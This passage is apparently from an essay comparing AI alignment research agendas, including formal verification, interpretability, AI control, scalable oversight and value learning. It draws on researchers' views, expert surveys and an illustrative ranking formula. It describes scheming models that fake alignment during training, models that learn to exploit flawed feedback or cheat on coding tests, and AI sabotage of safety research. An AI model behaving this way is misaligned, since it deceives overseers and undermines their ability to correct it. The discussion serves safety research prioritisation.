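The study of human error may even become more valuable. Christiano wanted a model of human mistakes so that machines could tell what people really want, but overseers need one to know when a reviewer's approval is reliable. If researchers knew which kinds of flaws auditors overlook in tidy code, they could direct automated checkers at those flaws and give less weight to the auditors' approval when training the next system. Researchers can measure what auditors miss directly by planting flaws in the code, so they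 need much less than a full account of human irrationality.

Inferring a complete reward function from observed behaviour loses the most value when checking is the constraint. It remains useful in narrow domains such as driving, where simple models of error work and people can see whether the car went the right way. A bank that needs a cryptographic library would gain little from a system that had watched its engineers for years, because the bank would still have to find out whether the keys were predictable.

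## Why do researchers rank these agendas differently?

Informed researchers would advise the bank to fund different work because they disagree about whether checking is easier than producing, whether the main danger is sabotage or honest error, whether methods that work on today's AI systems will work on stronger ones, and whether companies will pay for checking tools anyway. Misunderstanding each other probably explains little of the disagreement. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* describes an earlier survey in which alignment researchers doubted that current agendas cover the problem well, but predicted quite accurately how their field as a whole rated the research directions.

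### Is checking easier than producing?

In 2023, Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that checking work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. If an AI assistant reports a bug, a programmer can check it with much less effort than it would take to find every bug in the program. The main argument for automated checkers is therefore that people can supervise the assistant, and the assistant can help them supervise a system whose code they couldn't review alone.

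John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that checking work is, in general, easier than doing it. He imagines a hundred workers who each build one part of a product that fails if any part is faulty. When the product fails after launch, the worker who made one of the connectors still can't tell whether that connector was good. If each worker does the job properly 99% of the time, the product works 37% of the time, and a failure raises the chance that a particular worker made a mistake only from 1% to 1.6%. Finding the faulty part would be a large project of its own.

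Leike's example is about confirming a fault somebody has already found, while Wentworth wants to know whether a particular piece of work is good. The bank needs an answer to Wentworth's question. An assistant that reports fifty real bugs improves the library, but the auditors still don't know whether the library has a backdoor.

Reviewers are also at a disadvantage because they have to deal with whatever techniques the author used, while authors can keep to ones they understand. The bank can reduce this disadvantage by rejecting any code its auditors can't follow, but it would lose some good code and still accept bad code that the auditors wrongly believe they understand.

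Wentworth also doubts how well people can state what they want. He says he couldn't write a test for whether a fridge is the best one for him by his own long-term values, and that stating in a formal language what he wants from a program can take as much work as writing the program. Someone who agrees with him will be sceptical of specification tools as well as automated checkers. A funder thinking of the bank's library, which has a published standard, will rank formal tools higher than one thinking of ordinary apps.

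### Judging the work or judging how it was made

Carlsmith's distinction between output-focused and process-focused evaluation helps explain why people who agree about how hard an output is to check may still fund different research. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a string theory textbook written by professors is accurate. Examining the text is output-focused evaluation, while considering who wrote it and how is process-focused evaluation. Most real reviews combine the two.

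A scientist reviewing a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think that the colleague was trying to do honest work, but has much less reason to think this about an AI system. This weakens the argument that people who can recognise good alignment research by other people will also recognise it when an AI system writes it. The text may be equally hard to judge in both cases, but the reviewer has less other evidence to rely on when the author is an AI system.

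Formal proofs are the purest form of output-focused evaluation, because a proof checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Critics and debates also examine the output. Interpretability provides evidence about the process that produced the output. So does research on generalisation, which studies how behaviour learned on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't. Researchers who expect checks of the output to become too weak will favour interpretability and generalisation research.

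How soon that happens depends on the kind of work, and Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts text, and anyone can see whether it did. In ordinary science, people must also judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall strategy for AI safety, people can judge the work only by thinking and arguing about it. They have a good record of evaluating ordinary science, but a weak one with conceptual research, where disagreements can last for centuries.

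He would therefore automate empirical alignment research first, then use it to test ways of evaluating conceptual work. Experiments in 2026 give this plan some support. AI agents did well on alignment problems that came with a score and badly on two open-ended questions from AI conference papers. But those two questions were empirical, and human reviewers had little difficulty seeing what was wrong with the agents' answers, so people could evaluate this research even though the agents couldn't yet do it well.

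### Sabotage or honest error?

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-written safety research could be dangerously misleading even if no system intends harm. In 2025, Carlsmith thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming. He added that if AI systems could soon do most alignment research, they would probably resemble those models and might not scheme either.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, is more worried about hidden motives. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he describes three ways training could produce a misaligned model and recalls how likely he thought each was to be catastrophic in early 2024. He gave 5–10% to misalignment arising from learning to predict text alone, and had lowered this to 1–5% by late 2025. He gave 10–15% to further training bringing out a harmful character that the model had learned to imitate.

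Hubinger's largest estimate, 20–25%, was for training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Money and influence help with almost any long-term goal, so this training rewards a model for seeking them. A model with such a goal would also have a reason to appear aligned during training, because training might otherwise change the goal. Once the model appears aligned, training has nothing to correct. In late 2025, Hubinger still considered this the most concerning possibility, and thought developers had done little training of this kind.

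Two people can agree about how often sabotage happens and still disagree about how much it matters. Suppose 99 failures in 100 are honest errors that each do one unit of harm, and the other is sabotage. The sabotage accounts for two thirds of the total harm if it does 200 units, but only about a sixth if it does 20. A saboteur can choose where to do damage, so an average act of sabotage is likely to be worse than an average mistake, but nobody has good data on how much worse.

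Researchers who expect AI systems to make mostly honest errors should favour more varied reviewers, better tests, and research on generalisation, while those who expect sabotage should favour interpretability and AI control. Proofs should rank about the same either way, since they guard against both.

Carlsmith considers an uncomfortable combination of these methods. People could get useful research even from scheming systems if checks of the output were strong enough and other safeguards kept the systems from doing serious harm. He thinks this would work better for empirical or formally checkable research than for conceptual work, and would want people to use it only until they could rule out scheming.

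### Will today's methods work on stronger systems?

Leike and Hubinger largely agree about current models. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what models produce. Hubinger thinks people can oversee current models by reviewing their work directly, with AI help when there is a lot of it. Neither thinks anyone has solved the problem of overseeing systems much more capable than people.

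Leike thinks people may not have to work out directly how to align models more capable than they are. They need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and can be trusted to do it well. They should be able to follow its work, because it would be in their own field and at about their own level. That model could then work on aligning more capable ones. Leike also expects the transition to be gradual enough for safeguards to improve with each generation of models.

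Hubinger supports this plan but wants people to work on the hardest problems now. He expects that humans will still be doing much of the research when those problems arise, and that developers may have to solve some of them to make the automated researcher trustworthy. Time may also be short. Finally, he argues that people who have never worked on a problem can't give useful feedback to an AI system working on it.

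He lists interpretability first. More capable models will be better at behaving well during tests, but he sees no similar reason why they would get better at not *thinking* about the test. He would use interpretability to detect misalignment during training, and would deliberately build misaligned models whose faults show up only in their internals, so that researchers could practise fixing them. Such models, called model organisms, come second on his list, and scalable oversight comes third. He describes AI control as a second layer of defence that gains time if the other research isn't finished.

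Hubinger's argument is a reason to expect interpretability to hold up better than tests of behaviour, but Nanda's doubts and the *AuditBench* results suggest that its tools aren't yet reliable. A funder who cares about the next two years will give more weight to those results than one who cares about systems that don't yet exist.

Hubinger also argues that success with current models is weak evidence about later ones. A language model can imitate many characters, but a weak model imitates a superintelligent AI poorly, so training favours simpler characters, such as the machines in science fiction, whose misbehaviour is obvious. A stronger model could imitate a superintelligent character well, and if that character were misaligned, it would be much better at hiding its misalignment. Training current models not to blackmail people would then do little to prepare developers for stronger ones.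 This argument is speculative, but it explains how the same good test results can reassure one researcher and not another.

Other researchers have become more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough. He argues that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, so companies can learn from repeated failures. In January 2026, Dalrymple, who leads the British programme on guaranteed safe AI, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

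Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which developed much of the work on AI control, told Transformer that simple methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected. He still expects many things to break down once models are far more capable than people. Anthropic's experience fits both the worried and the hopeful view. Its audits missed serious misalignment before release, as Hubinger would fear, but the company found out and added new tests, as Garriga-Alonso would expect.

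### Will companies pay for checking anyway?

Funding achieves little when it goes to work a company would have done anyway. Carlsmith points out that many people outside alignment research face the same evaluation problems. A company that wants AI to design products, plan its strategy, or look for cancer treatments also has to tell good work from bad. A model that cheats on coding tests will slow down its developer's research. He therefore expects companies to put a lot of effort into these problems and thinks many of their solutions will be useful for alignment.

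He sees limits to this. Mistakes in other fields may do less harm, so companies may accept checks that are too weak for safety research. The solutions may also come too late if AI speeds up AI research long before it transforms biology. And conceptual alignment research may remain harder to evaluate than anything companies want to automate.

There is some evidence of demand. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes concerns about reliability and security as among the main obstacles to adopting AI agents. But its contributors believe that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and they call for stronger incentives to use them. Companies that neglect the safeguards they already have may not pay to invent better ones. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues,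 2026) similarly calls for public funding for security measures that no single company can justify commercially.

Companies will probably pay most for checks that prevent failures their customers would notice. Suppliers have a good reason to buy tools that find crashes, because a bank soon notices when its software library crashes, though it may never learn that an attacker can predict its keys. Formal tools help with both problems, and makers of chips and aircraft also buy them. Interpretability has far fewer potential buyers because customers usually can't see a model's internals, so its funding depends heavily on a few AI developers and on donors.

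### What surveys of experts have found

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, tried to measure which research on AI reliability and security experts consider most promising. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated the research areas in each from 1 to 5 on two statements:

- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
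- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

Each area's promise score is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the highest possible score is 25. Of the 105 areas, 76 received enough ratings to be ranked. The ones closest to the agendas discussed here came out as follows:

| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People rating importance |
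|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Managing conflicts between different values | 10 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 18.00 | 4 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 8 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 4 |
| Pluralistic value alignment | 19 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 | 4 |
| Debate | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 |
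| Eliciting latent knowledge | 39 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 8 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 12 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 11 |

Agent monitoring did very well, but two areas concerned with values ranked far above debate and formal verification, so these results don't support a simple preference for checking over values. Practical work generally scored better than theory, and six of the top ten areas were about evaluating dangerous capabilities.

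Formal verification ranked 54th mainly because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much. If its importance score had stayed the same but its tractability score had matched control's, it would have scored 16.2 and ranked 19th. Respondents gave these ratings before AI systems became good at writing formal proofs, so its tractability may well have risen since. The area's name also covers verifying AI systems themselves, which is much harder than verifying a program that an AI system wrote.

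The averages also hide disagreement. The variance of the ratings, averaged over importance and tractability, was 2.80 for verifiable architectures, the highest of any area, and 0.47 for agent monitoring. The maximum on a five-point scale is about 4, reached when half the respondents answer 1 and the other half 5. Many experts held strong and opposite views of verifiable architectures, but a funder who sees only that the area ranked 45th might think they found it mediocre.

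With so few ratings, small changes can move an area a long way. If one of the four people who rated the importance of control had scored it one point lower, control would have dropped from 15th to about 20th. Different people rated each area, and they mostly rated their own fields, so some of the differences may reflect how enthusiastic each group was. The two-year horizon also disadvantages slow research. For instance, O'Brien and colleagues think eliciting latent knowledge probably needs a longer and larger programme. They recommend treating all the rankings as a rough guide.

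Newer studies cover different questions. Gekker and colleagues ranked priorities in AI security, drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts. Research on AI that writes more secure code came fifth in importance, protocols for auditing AI companies and systems came seventh, and formal verification of security properties came ninth. None of these was among the six most cost-effective priorities. The ranking covers only security, so it can't show whether experts now prefer formal verification to value learning.

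Some of the paper's authors also have commercial interests in its recommendations. One co-founded a startup that develops oversight tools for AI agents, and the authors disclose that its products align closely with several recommendations, including the one on formal verification. But the experts' input determined the ranking, and RAND, the research organisation that employs several of the authors, asked independent reviewers to look for signs of bias.

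*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a much larger sample, with 272 experts, but they ranked risks rather than research. They weren't asked which safeguards would work or how easily anyone could reduce each risk. They disagreed more about misalignment than about some other risks, partly because there is no historical record to use in estimating how often it causes harm. Anyone who ranks research agendas has the same difficulty estimating what share of failures each agenda would prevent.

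### What organisations ask for

Anthropic's Alignment Science team has published a list of research it would like to see. The list covers measuring models' capabilities and alignment, studying what models are thinking, AI control, scalable oversight and resistance to attack. Formal verification and value learning have no sections of their own. The team calls the list a "tasting menu" and says it includes work it lacks the capacity to do itself, so the team doesn't necessarily consider an omitted subject unimportant.

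The team considers oversight hardest when the feedback has systematic errors that a model can predict. It compares this to a student who learns to write answers that a less intelligent teacher will mark highly, even when the student knows they are wrong. One solution is better feedback. The team also hopes that honest answers have something in common inside a model, so that overseers could recognise what the model believes without judging whether it is right.

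Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute also start from the problem of systematic errors in human judgement. They regard scalable oversight and research on generalisation as the leading ways to train AI systems to do reliable work that people can't easily judge, though they expect new difficulties with both. They put less emphasis on monitoring and control than Anthropic's team does, which is unsurprising because their paper assumes the systems aren't scheming. The paper presents the views of four researchers and isn't an official ranking by the institute.

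*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes specification, verification and control without ranking them against each other. Its most urgent priorities include finding ways to verify oversight that developers have delegated to AI systems, because people may struggle to understand how that oversight works. It also gives more attention than the previous year's edition to helping society withstand failures that nobody prevented. A document that needs so many people's support tends to include most of their preferred subjects, so it is better evidence of what researchers consider worth doing than of what they would do first.

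### A ranking with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how these disagreements can change a ranking. Let the value $V$ of extra work on an agenda be

$$V = f \times p \times u$$

where $f$ is the share of failures that the agenda addresses, $p$ is the chance that the extra work succeeds, and $u$ is the share of the work that nobody would do otherwise. All the numbers in this table are invented:

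| Agenda | $f$ | $p$ | $u$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal tools | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.018 |
| Interpretability | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.024 |
| Value learning | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.007 |
| Formal tools, if the market does less | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.042 |
| Value learning, if intent is the bottleneck | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.028 |

Interpretability ranks highest in the first three rows because companies are expected to do most of the work on formal tools anyway. If companies do less of that work, so that $u$ for formal tools is 0.7, formal tools move well ahead. The order changes when $u$ passes 0.4. The order would also change if the chance of success for interpretability were 7% instead of 10%, and nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to distinguish between the two.

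Value learning ranks last if it addresses a tenth of failures. If the main obstacle is specifying what is wanted, and value learning therefore addresses four tenths, it ranks above both of the other agendas as estimated in their original rows. Its lead would probably be larger than the table suggests, because difficulty in checking work would then cause a smaller share of failures, leaving the other two agendas less to prevent.

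The formula counts a leaked key and a badly named function as one failure each, so $f$ should be a share of the expected harm. It also treats the agendas as independent, but specification tools and proof tools are worth more together than their separate scores suggest, and two kinds of checker that catch the same errors are worth less.

Even so, people who disagree about a ranking could use the formula to find out which factor they disagree about. The following beliefs would probably move each agenda most:

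| Agenda | Belief that would raise its rank most | Belief that would lower its rank most |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing specifications | People can state most important goals precisely if they have good tools | Writing a faithful specification usually takes as much work as the task itself |
| Outputs that come with proofs | Companies will leave most of the work on proof tools undone | Companies will build these tools without outside funding |
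| Automated checkers | Checking is easier than producing, even when the author is hostile | Checkers miss mostly the same errors as the systems they check |
| Interpretability | Stronger models will be able to hide sabotage from every check of their outputs | Most of the harm will come from honest errors |
| Limits on what untrusted systems can do | Models may sabotage work before anyone can reliably detect it | Systems will soon be capable enough to get around the limits |
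| Value learning | Unclear goals cause more harm than failed checks | Models already know what people want, and the difficulty is getting them to act on it |
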